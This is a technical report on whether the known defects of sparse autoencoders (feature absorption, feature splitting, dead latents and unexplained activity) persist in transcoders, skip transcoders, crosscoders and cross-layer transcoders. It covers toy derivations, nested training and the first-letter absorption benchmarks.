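# Whether feature absorption, feature splitting and dead latents persist in transcoders and crosscoders

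## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders: what each is trained to do

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. They are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computation. The parts are learned units called latents. Only a few latents are active on any one word of text, and they often match a recognisable concept, such as a Polish surname or an American city. Many papers call these units "features", but this report uses "feature" only for the concept in the model, because a latent may not match that concept exactly.

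Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have several well-documented defects. A latent for a general concept can fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover (feature absorption), and a single concept can split across several latents as researchers add more (feature splitting). Some latents never activate (dead latents), and SAEs leave some of the model's activity unexplained. Since 2024, many researchers have turned to successors of the SAE (transcoders, skip transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders), largely because they are better suited to tracing computation. The question is whether these defects persist in the successors.

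Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wrote that transcoders and SAEs differ only in their training objective. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, concluded that changing the objective does not fix the inefficiencies of training, so SAEs' defects should carry over. However, the objective determines which latents are worth having, so a different one could plausibly change where absorption and splitting occur.

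### Residual streams, MLP blocks and superposition

A modern language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it carries a long vector of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A layer has two components. Attention moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP block, then transforms each token's vector separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number that results (these numbers are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. If x is the residual stream as it enters the block, the block computes

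y = MLP(x)

and the stream continues as x + y. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unrolling this recursion gives a plain sum: at any depth, the residual stream equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. That is why one can ask how much each earlier component contributed.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with n numbers per token represents far more than n features by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions nearly at right angles to each other. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large models and that neurons can mix concepts for other reasons.

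If superposition is roughly right, an activation vector x is a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set. A sparse dictionary is an attempt to recover that set. It is a matrix D with many more columns than rows, such that x ≈ Dz, where almost all the coefficients in z are zero. Classical dictionary learning, which goes back to work on natural images in the 1990s, searched for a good z separately for each input. That is too slow for a language model, so an SAE has an encoder that predicts z in one step.

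### Five designs in one notation

Let E be the encoder matrix, D the decoder matrix, b and b′ constant vectors, and σ an activation rule that sets most entries to zero. The vector z has one entry per latent, and its length m is the dictionary width. Row i of E determines when latent i is active. Column i of D, written d_i, is the direction that latent i adds to the output, scaled by its activation z_i.

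**Sparse autoencoder.** An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself:

z = σ(E x + b), x̂ = D z + b′

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term of the loss is reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. The penalty sums the activations instead of counting the active latents because a count provides no gradient for training. Training could lower this sum without making the activations any sparser, by shrinking every z_i and lengthening every d_i to match, so researchers usually fix each d_i at length one.

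**Transcoder.** A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but its target is the output of the MLP block:

ŷ = D z + b′

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The change matters for studying how the block computes. Suppose an SAE latent for Polish surnames before the block helps activate a latent after it on one sentence. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same on other sentences, because the path runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder replaces those neurons. The direct contribution of latent i in one layer to latent j in a later layer, at the same token, is then z_i × (d_i · e_j), where e_j is the encoder vector of latent j. Only z_i depends on the sentence, because the weights fix the dot product.

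**Skip transcoder.** A skip transcoder adds a linear path from input to output:

ŷ = D z + W_skip x + b′

Paulo and colleagues introduced the linear skip connection to address a mismatch of rank. With a few dozen latents active, a transcoder can move its output in only a few dozen directions, whereas the MLP block behaves locally like a linear map with many more. The matrix W_skip supplies the missing directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found in *Gemma Scope 2*, a large open release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, that the skip connection lowers reconstruction error for both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. But the linear path has no sparsity penalty and no latents, so whatever it reconstructs is not broken down into interpretable units.

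**Crosscoder.** A crosscoder has one set of latents for several layers at once. If x_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, then

z = σ(Σ_ℓ E_ℓ x_ℓ + b), x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ z + b′_ℓ

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖x_ℓ − x̂_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i (Σ_ℓ ‖d_{ℓ,i}‖)

Each crosscoder latent has a single activation but a separate decoder vector d_{ℓ,i} for every layer, so its direction can change from layer to layer. This design was meant to avoid the redundancy of describing the same feature separately at each layer. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which three features persist through several layers. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents to describe them, while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

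The crosscoder's sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its decoder vectors' lengths across layers. Lindsey and colleagues found that using the length of all the decoder vectors joined into one instead gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active latents. They kept the sum because it makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs and makes layer-specific latents easier to find. A crosscoder can also be trained on activations from two models, instead of several layers, to compare them. In a "weakly causal" crosscoder, each encoder takes its input from only one layer, and the decoder reconstructs that layer and later ones.

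**Cross-layer transcoder.** A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) combines the transcoder's target with the crosscoder's reach. Its latents belong to particular layers. Each reads the residual stream at its own layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

z_ℓ = σ(E_ℓ x_ℓ), ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} z_k

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_{ℓ,i}‖ z_{ℓ,i})

Here d_{ℓ,i} is all of a latent's decoder vectors joined end to end, and c is a constant. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained this version at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. Because the tanh function levels off at one, a strongly active latent adds about one unit to the penalty however large its activation, so the penalty roughly counts the active latents. Implementations vary slightly. For example, *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training CLTs, keeps a constant vector in the encoder that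 Ameisen and colleagues leave out.

| Design | Input to the latents | Target | Sparsity penalty in the standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | The same activation | Sum of activations |
| Transcoder | MLP input | MLP output | Sum of activations |
| Skip transcoder | MLP input | MLP output, with help from a linear path | On the latents only; the linear path is free |
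| Crosscoder | Activations of several layers or models | All of those activations | Activations times decoder lengths, summed over layers or models |
| Cross-layer transcoder | MLP input at one layer per latent | MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones | Near-count of active latents, weighted by joint decoder length |

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders are trained to predict different targets, but all must do so with few active latents. Any defect caused by this sparsity constraint should therefore persist in transcoders and crosscoders.

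A crosscoder's sparsity penalty, however, increases with each layer in which a latent has an appreciable decoder vector. The CLT's penalty flattens, so a latent that is already strongly active can write to further layers with almost no added penalty. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible sign of a similar incentive in a CLT for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base, trained with a fixed number of active latents instead of a penalty. That CLT had 13.8 active latents per token on layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, and only 0.9 on the last layer.

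### L0, FVU and the activation rules

Two numbers describe how well a dictionary does its job. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the target:

FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²

where ȳ is the target's average and E‖·‖² stands for the mean squared length over tokens. An FVU of zero means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of one is what a dictionary would get by always outputting the average.

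FVU and L0 are hard to compare between designs. The FVU of an SAE on the residual stream is the fraction of variance left unexplained in x, while that of a transcoder is the fraction left unexplained in y, so 20 percent does not mean the same thing for both. L0 is also hard to compare once latents span layers. For a CLT, it is usually a total over all layers. For a crosscoder, the comparison depends on the question. Lindsey and colleagues found that the crosscoder had a large advantage over separate SAEs when they counted the latents needed to describe the whole model. When they judged how well latents describe any single layer, the crosscoder used its latents more efficiently but needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss.

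The activation rule σ sets which latents count as active, and the rule turns out to matter a good deal for the defects. The early choice was ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero and leaves the rest of the work to the penalty. This has a side effect, because a penalty on the size of activations pulls them down even when the latent is plainly relevant. Three later rules avoid that:

- **TopK** keeps the k largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest. L0 is then fixed in advance, and the loss needs no sparsity penalty.
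- **BatchTopK** keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so that a difficult token can have more active latents than an easy one. No such batch exists when the dictionary is in use, so researchers estimate a threshold afterwards.
- **JumpReLU** keeps a latent only if its value exceeds a threshold, which training learns separately for each latent. The penalty can then be on L0 itself, with an approximate gradient for the thresholds.

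Each rule had a drawback in the experiments of Zhuo and colleagues. The FVU of a BatchTopK CLT rose from 26.98 percent in training to 29.04 percent once estimated thresholds replaced selection across the batch, because the thresholds were too high and left 289 latents active instead of 360. The target for the JumpReLU version was also 360 active latents, but the number stalled at 452.

### The four defects

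*Feature absorption* occurs when a general latent does not fire where it should because a more specific latent has taken over its content. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a latent for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. Anyone who used it to detect mentions of American cities would miss the two largest.

*Feature splitting* occurs when a wider dictionary divides one concept among several narrower latents. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a latent that fires on every sense of the word "bank" may split into separate latents for investment banks and river banks, which is arguably an improvement. It may instead split into latents that each detect the bare token in a slightly different setting, which is not an improvement.

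A *dead latent* is one that has not fired over a specified, large number of tokens. The number matters because a latent for a rare concept can look dead in a small sample.

*Dark matter* is the part of a model's activations or computation that the dictionary does not explain. FVU measures how large this part is but doesn't show what it contains.

Absorption and splitting are harder to detect than the size of the dark matter because they can leave reconstruction unchanged. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) demonstrates this with two small formal models. In the model of splitting, a parent latent with activation z and direction d is replaced by children that share the direction d and divide the inputs between them, so their contributions still add up to zd on every input. In the model of absorption, the general latent is kept for inputs where the specific one is inactive,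 and a single latent with a merged direction replaces the pair on the rest. The output is again unchanged. A dictionary can therefore have either defect without any rise in FVU, and better reconstruction in a successor doesn't show that it has fixed them.

### Replacement models, attribution graphs and why holes mislead

These defects matter more because transcoders and CLTs are meant for tracing computation, not just for labeling. Ameisen and colleagues start with a replacement model, a copy of the language model in which the CLT's reconstructions replace every MLP output. When this copy ran on its own, using the largest CLT for an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original's prediction was wrong or highly confident.

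To match the original model more closely, researchers build a local replacement model for one prompt at a time. It freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors that the original model produced on that prompt and adds the reconstruction errors back in, so its outputs are identical to the original's. Because everything nonlinear between the latents is fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. An attribution graph displays these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the candidate output tokens. The weight of an edge from one latent to another is the earlier latent's activation times a fixed connection strength. A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. Cutting the number of nodes tenfold typically reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

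A graph can match the model's outputs exactly without describing the mechanism the model uses, and the defects add their own distortions. For example, the American cities latent does not activate on a prompt about Los Angeles, so it has no node in the graph. A reader could easily conclude that the general concept of an American city played no part in the answer, when the dictionary may have absorbed that concept into the Los Angeles latent. Splitting can make one mechanism look like several, since a different fragment appears on each prompt. Dark matter appears as error nodes, which have no inputs, so tracing stops there. Experiments that suppress or amplify latents in the original model can catch some of these mistakes, but Ameisen and colleagues describe the checks they ran as very coarse.

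### What counts as solved

A defect counts as solved only if the same measurement on a comparable dictionary no longer detects it. "Comparable" means the same language model and layers, a similar width and L0, and as far as possible the same activation rule and amount of training. Otherwise, the defect may be reduced or inherited, a new defect may have replaced it, or nobody may have measured it.

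Zhuo and colleagues' results on dead latents show why the conditions need to be strict. They trained four cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on the same model, each with 32,768 latents per layer and 3.2 billion training tokens, and called a latent dead if it had not fired in about 8.2 million tokens. The three versions with a TopK-type rule had 3.0 to 3.2 percent dead latents, while the JumpReLU version had 41.2 percent. The architecture cannot explain this gap, because all four were CLTs. The comparison does not fully isolate the activation rule, because the JumpReLU version ended with a higher L0 and used a different auxiliary loss, an extra training term meant to revive dead latents. But someone comparing a TopK SAE with the JumpReLU CLT would probably have blamed the cross-layer design for a problem that came from the activation rule and its training recipe.

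Matched comparisons of this kind take a lot of compute for the largest designs. A CLT needs a decoder from each layer to itself and to every later layer, which comes to 666 decoders for a model with 36 layers. Barez and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 3,800 hours on a high-end GPU to train a CLT for Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model, and a controlled test needs at least two dictionaries.

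## Why training for sparsity produces feature absorption

A calculation with two concepts and two latents is enough to show why absorption lowers an SAE's loss, without matched training runs, which take a lot of compute. The same calculation can be repeated for a transcoder or crosscoder by changing the target.

### A parent concept and a child concept

Suppose a model represents a general concept, the parent, and a more specific concept, the child, by perpendicular unit vectors p and c. The child never occurs without the parent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which named feature absorption, gives the example of "starts with S" as the parent and "short" as the child. Suppose the parent occurs alone on 8 percent of tokens and with the child on 2 percent. The activation vector is then p on the 8 percent, p + c on the 2 percent, and zero on the remaining 90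 percent.

Two different dictionaries reconstruct these vectors without error. The *separate* dictionary has one latent per concept, with encoders p and c and decoders p and c. The *absorbing* dictionary has a latent for "p without c" and another for "p and c":

- The "p without c" latent has encoder p − c and decoder p. When only the parent is present, its activation is p · (p − c) = 1. When both are present, it is (p + c) · (p − c) = 0, so the latent is silent.
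- The "p and c" latent has encoder √2 c and decoder (p + c)/√2, which has length one. It is silent on the parent alone. When both are present its activation is √2, and it adds √2 × (p + c)/√2 = p + c to the output.

| | Separate dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Activations when only p is present (8% of tokens) | 1 | 1 |
| Activations when p and c are present (2% of tokens) | 1 and 1 | √2 |
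| Expected L0 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Expected sum of activations | 0.12 | about 0.108 |

A standard SAE's sparsity penalty measures the sum of activations, known as the L1 cost. The absorbing and non-absorbing dictionaries both reconstruct perfectly, so the absorbing dictionary's lower L1 cost gives it the lower loss, however small the penalty's weight λ is. This produces a latent for words starting with S that does not fire on "short".

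Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this for a whole family of dictionaries. A number δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), the encoders are p − δc and c, and the decoders are p and c + δp. If the parent occurs alone with probability a and with the child with probability b, reconstruction is perfect for every δ and the L1 cost is

a + b(2 − δ)

At full absorption this gives 0.10 in the example, not 0.108, because their merged decoder is longer than one. Rescaling it to length one, a step worked out here, changes the cost to

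a + b(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

This loss also falls continuously from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so the conclusion still holds, but the reduction is about 10 percent instead of 17. Even a slight hole in the parent latent lowers the loss, so gradient descent can move steadily downhill to absorption.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training a four-latent SAE on four orthogonal features, one present on 25 percent of inputs and the other three on 5 percent each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features could occur only with the frequent one, the frequent feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and the rare feature's latent learned a decoder that combined the two directions. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features.

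Real concepts are less regular, and in the same experiments, irregular features were sometimes only partly absorbed. A merged latent can only add p and c in a fixed ratio, so when the parent's strength varied, the parent latent still fired weakly as a correction. Its activation was 0.22 when both features had strength 1.00, and zero when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When the child occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time, the parent latent's activation on tokens with both was 0.67 instead of 1.00. A test that looks only for parent latents that don't fire will therefore miss some absorption.

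Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a more general argument that doesn't compare two particular dictionaries. Suppose we subtract each latent's average activation and rescale so that "off" equals −1. At any optimum of the L1 loss, minus the cosine of the angle between two latents' decoders must lie within the range of values that one latent takes while the other is off. A child latent is always off when its parent latent is off, so that range is the single value −1. The cosine must then be 1, which makes the two decoders identical, so a complete parent latent and a separate child latent cannot coexist at an optimum. The absorbing pair from the example satisfies the condition because the "p and c" latent is sometimes on while the "p without c" latent is off.

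This proof assumes an ideal encoder and an L1 penalty. Dorrell also checked a trained SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and found no violation in 14 million pairs of latents on text like its training data. Violations did appear on French Wikipedia, where, for example, a latent for French loan words was on whenever a latent for words such as "as" or "like" was on. So the holes fit the training text, and the same SAE can behave differently on other text.

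In a language model, the absorbed direction also affects the output. Chanin and colleagues found that in an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, a latent for words starting with S did not fire on "short", but a latent for the word "short" did. The "short" latent's decoder was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off had no significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

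### Activation rules without an L1 penalty

A TopK dictionary has no penalty on activations, so absorption lowers the loss by improving reconstruction instead. On a token with both concepts, the separate dictionary uses two of its k active latents for p and c, while the absorbing dictionary uses one. The freed slot goes to the next-largest latent. If that latent represents a feature of strength s at right angles to the others, the squared error on the token falls by s². Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE on a toy problem with 12 features, and in TopK SAEs for the language model Llama 3.2 1B.

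With JumpReLU and an L0 penalty, full absorption lowers the penalty by 0.02 out of 0.12, a larger share than under L1. But the penalty falls only when the parent latent's activation drops below its threshold. At δ = 0.5 the latent is still active, so L0 has not changed. This makes the larger reduction harder to reach by small steps, so the toy case doesn't show whether JumpReLU dictionaries are more or less prone to absorption in practice.

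### Transcoders

The published derivations above concern SAEs, and the closest to covering transcoders and crosscoders as well is *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025). It writes all three as one objective in which every feature has an input direction and an output direction. It proves that if one latent can respond to a group of sub-concepts, such as four dog breeds, then an encoder also exists that gives one breed its own latent and leaves the general latent with the other three. It also argues that training can get stuck in such solutions. However, its general objective has no sparsity penalty, and its parent concept is only a group of sub-concepts with no direction of its own. The theorem shows that absorption is possible in all three designs, but not that it lowers the loss.

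To fill that gap, the calculations below extend the toy case to transcoders, skip transcoders, crosscoders and CLTs. They were done for this report and are not published results. They show where there is an incentive for absorption, but not how often absorption occurs in trained dictionaries.

For a transcoder, let p and c be directions in the input to the MLP block. Suppose the block writes a vector u when the parent is present and adds a vector v when the child is present too. The target is then u on 8 percent of tokens and u + v on 2 percent. The separate dictionary has encoders p and c and decoders along u and v. The absorbing dictionary uses the same encoder trick as before, with decoders along u and u + v. On a token with both concepts, absorption lowers the L1 cost by

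‖u‖ + ‖v‖ − ‖u + v‖

This saving is never negative, by the triangle inequality. If u and v have length one and are at right angles, it is 2 − √2, the same as in the SAE. The formula now depends on the angle between the effects rather than the angle between the input directions. The L0 saving is one latent per token as long as both effects are nonzero.

**Training for sparsity doesn't favor absorption in a transcoder if the block ignores the parent.** If u = 0, the target is zero when the parent is alone and v when the child is present. One latent that reads c and writes v reproduces this target with an L0 of 0.02, so there is no parent latent that could fail to fire when the child is present. For example, suppose an MLP block looks up the meaning of "short" and makes no use of first letters. A transcoder for that block doesn't need to represent "starts with S", but an SAE on the block's input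 still has to reconstruct that direction, so absorption still lowers its training loss.

The incentive also disappears if v = 0, because the block then treats the child like any other case of the parent, and one latent that reads p and writes u is enough. Using a separate copy of that latent for the child would not change the penalty.

The dependence on effects also makes holes harder to interpret. For example, a block might write "name the state" after every American city except Washington, D.C., which is not in a state. Then v = −u, and the sparsest transcoder has a single latent for American cities that does not activate on Washington. This hole accurately describes the block's rule, but someone who compares the latent with a list of American cities would count it as a failure.

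Transcoders should absorb less often than SAEs on the same text, because some parent features have no effect on a given block. When a parent and child both have an effect, in different directions, the incentive to absorb is the same as in SAEs.

### Skip transcoders

A skip transcoder can carry the parent's effect in its linear path. Suppose the block writes u in proportion to the strength of p, which is linear, and writes v only when c passes some threshold, which is nonlinear. Setting W_skip to u pᵀ turns any amount of p in the input into the same amount of u in the output, which reproduces the parent's effect without adding to L0. The only latent still needed is one that reads c and writes v, so L0 falls to 0.02 and there is no parent latent in which a hole could form.

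W_skip can handle only a limited number of parents. The same matrix applies to every token, and the input contains far more features than dimensions, so a row that reads p also picks up every other feature that overlaps with p, which adds error. Accepting this error is most likely to be worthwhile for frequent features with strong effects. Parents are by definition more frequent than their children, so they are better candidates.

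A skip transcoder may thus have few absorbed latents either because its general latents fire wherever they should or because it has few general latents. A parent feature handled by the linear path instead of a latent has no node of its own in an attribution graph.

### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

In a crosscoder over L layers, let the parent and child have unit directions p_ℓ and c_ℓ at each layer, again at right angles. The standard penalty adds up decoder lengths across layers, so on a token with both concepts it is 2L for the separate dictionary and √2 L for the absorbing dictionary. With 18 layers, absorption lowers the expected penalty from 2.16 to about 1.95. The incentive to absorb is no stronger than in an SAE, however, because the crosscoder's reconstruction error is also summed over the layers and grows in proportion.

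Separate SAEs can absorb a concept at one layer and represent it properly at the next, but a crosscoder latent that is inactive on "short" is inactive at every layer. This can include layers where the model has not yet computed the child concept, because a standard crosscoder's encoder reads all the layers together. Suppose the parent is present at ten layers and the child only at the last five. On a token with both, the sparsity penalty is 10 + 5 = 15 for a dictionary that keeps them separate and 5 + 5√2, or about 12.1, for one that absorbs the parent. The penalty therefore still favors absorption, which leaves the parent latent inactive at the first five layers too.

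A weakly causal crosscoder avoids this particular distortion, because a latent that reads only an early layer cannot exclude a child that appears later.

The same protection applies to a CLT, but it doesn't help with pairs such as "starts with S" and "short" if both are present in the residual stream from the beginning. Because the CLT's penalty nearly counts active latents, merging two long decoder vectors into one longer vector adds almost nothing to the penalty, and full absorption reduces it by nearly one latent. The exemption for ignored parents is also narrower for a CLT. A per-layer transcoder doesn't need to represent a parent that its block ignores, whereas a CLT latent that reads the parent is useful if any block from that layer onwards responds to it.

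### How absorption differs from ordinary splitting

The same reduction in L0 produces feature splitting. Suppose the parent occurs on 10 percent of tokens, always with one of two children, each on 5 percent. A dictionary with a parent latent and two child latents has an L0 of 0.20. Replacing them with two merged latents, each representing one child together with the parent, reduces L0 to 0.10. The merged latents cover all of the parent's tokens, so no separate parent latent is needed. In absorption, they cover only some of those tokens, and a latent remains for the rest. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others".

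Absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting when reading the dictionary. In another of the Gemma SAEs that Chanin and colleagues studied, one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise as first-letter latents, and adding them together recovers the concept. A latent that has lost cases to absorption still looks as if it represents the whole concept. The missing cases are in latents that seem to be about something else, such as the word "short", where a reader would have little reason to look for first letters.

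### Nested training

A small dictionary has no room for very specific latents, so its general latents should miss fewer of the inputs that fit them. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

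Their solution, named after Russian nesting dolls, is to train dictionaries of several sizes inside each other. If x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents only, the loss adds up the errors at every size:

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + auxiliary loss

The first latents must reconstruct the activation as well as they can without help from later ones, which discourages absorption. In the toy case, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the first latent and the full dictionary contains both. If the first latent represents p, the inner dictionary misses c on 2 percent of tokens, for an expected error of 0.02. If it represents "p without c", the inner dictionary outputs nothing on those tokens and misses p + c, for an expected error of 0.04. With an L1 penalty at both sizes, absorption lowers the total penalty by about 0.032λ, so by this report's calculation it reduces the total loss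 only if λ exceeds about 0.63. A penalty that strong would shrink an activation of 1 by nearly a third. Without nesting, absorption reduces the loss for any λ above zero.

Bussmann and colleagues confirmed the effect on a synthetic tree of parent and child features. In a standard SAE, parent latents stopped activating when a child feature was present, but in a nested SAE with the same number of latents, they stayed active. The nested SAEs they trained on Gemma-2-2B also had lower absorption, but slightly worse reconstruction.

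The nested loss can be applied to a transcoder by replacing x with the MLP output y, but how well it prevents absorption then depends on the size of the parent's effect, u. If u is at right angles to the child's effect, v, absorbing the parent adds ‖u‖² to the inner error on each token where both concepts are present. As u gets smaller, this added error shrinks faster than the reduction in the penalty does. If v has length one and u is a tenth as long, absorption lowers the total loss once λ exceeds about 0.05. General concepts with weak effects on the block's output would therefore still be prone to absorption.

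*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated concepts together instead of learning clean general ones, because a blend reconstructs more of the activation than any pure concept does. In the toy case, the best single latent tilts about 13 degrees from p towards c, which cuts the inner error from 0.020 to about 0.015. The child's share of that latent is 0.24 times the parent's. This is close to the ratio of about a quarter in the SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained with the child present on a fifth of the parent's tokens, as it is here. Dorrell's conditions also imply that an optimal dictionary with a latent for "dog" and none for "labrador" must mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent.

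This mixing, which they call hedging, comes from the reconstruction error. When the concepts form a strict hierarchy, a stronger sparsity penalty does not remove it, because the blended latent fires on exactly the same tokens as a pure one would. Hedging also needs only a correlation between concepts, so it may be more widespread than absorption. To measure it, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and checked whether the old decoders lost components along the new ones. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

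Nested training therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging, because its inner dictionaries are small. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues used this to balance the two errors by weighting the loss at each dictionary size separately. In a toy problem with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner loss made the errors almost cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, weighting each size at about 0.75 times the next larger one beat both standard and ordinary nested SAEs on several benchmarks, including how well a few latents can classify a concept, and kept absorption low. But the best balance depends on how often each child occurs with its parent, and they showed that a single weight cannot always cancel both errors for every latent.

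## Absorption scores of transcoders and skip transcoders

The toy calculations show where training favors absorption in transcoders. Testing whether trained transcoders absorb features requires concepts with known labels, and almost all the evidence so far comes from spelling. Whether a token starts with S is easy to check, and the hierarchy is strict because "short" always starts with S.

### The first-letter test

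Chanin and colleagues designed the test for SAEs on the residual stream. It has five steps:

1. Collect tokens that consist only of English letters, with an optional leading space. The first letter is the known label. Put each token in a prompt that gives a few words with their first letters and then asks for this token's first letter. Record the residual stream at the token, and set aside 20 percent of the tokens for testing.
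2. For each letter, train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector. Its weights give a direction p for "starts with S". If the probe classifies a token correctly, the activation contains the information.
3. Find the latents that track the letter. Train a classifier that sees only the best latent, then the best two, and so on. An additional latent counts as one of the letter's latents if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of the true cases it catches.) Separate latents for "l" and "L" therefore both count, and harmless splitting doesn't look like absorption.
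4. Among the test tokens, find the misses. These are tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's latents fires.
5. For each miss, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if each active latent were zero. The token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect points at least slightly along p (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0, measured in the raw scores the model gives to candidate next tokens.

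The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They consider the rate an underestimate because it leaves out tokens on which two latents share the letter's direction or the letter's own latent still fires weakly.

The test was run on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set of open SAEs for Gemma 2. The absorption rate rose with dictionary width and with sparsity, and it showed no clear pattern by layer. The test stops working beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then attention has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model answers, so zeroing a latent at the word has almost no effect.

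### The SAEBench score

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a public set of tests for SAEs, dropped the ablation step to cover all layers. In its first version, a miss counts as absorbed if another latent fires on it, has a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with p, and supplies at least 40 percent of the activation's component along p. This projection score measures which latents carry the letter's direction, but not whether the model uses them.

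In the full paper of the same name, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) replaced the yes-or-no count with a fraction, because they had often seen letter latents that still fired weakly and several latents sharing the rest. Let M be the sum of z_i (d_i · p) over the letter's own latents, and A the same sum over all other latents that point along p. If the probe is right and M falls short of the activation's full component along p, then

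score = A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is zero. The final figure is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

In the toy SAE with an irregular parent feature, the parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 on tokens with both concepts. If the merged latent supplies the remaining 0.78, such a token has a fractional absorption score of 0.78, but it doesn't count as absorption under the original test because the parent latent fired.

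The fractional score can also overstate absorption, because the default settings set no minimum share or similarity for the other latents. If a letter latent supplies 7 of 10 units along p and 50 unrelated latents each happen to supply 0.06, the score is 0.30, although no latent has absorbed anything.

### Where the score can mislead

Dead latents can make a dictionary's absorption score misleadingly low. In the first round of SAEBench results, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other SAEs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the ReLU training recipe, they found that ReLU SAEs had the most. They believe the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents, presumably because a latent for "short" that never fires cannot absorb the "starts with S" feature.

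The model also has to represent the concept robustly. In all their tests that rely on labelled concepts, including absorption, Karvonen and colleagues saw quite different patterns on Pythia-160M, a small open model, than on Gemma-2-2B. They suspect that small models represent concepts such as spelling only weakly, and based their main comparisons on Gemma.

Outside spelling, the two ways of scoring can disagree. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák applied both to whether a token starts with a capital letter. The projection score detected absorption on 12 percent of 130 candidate tokens, compared with 3 percent for a random direction. The ablation test detected none on 727 candidate tokens in Gemma-2-2B and 273 in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B did the task with 91 percent accuracy, and at the same layer the ablation test detected absorption in spelling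 at a rate of 4.5 percent.

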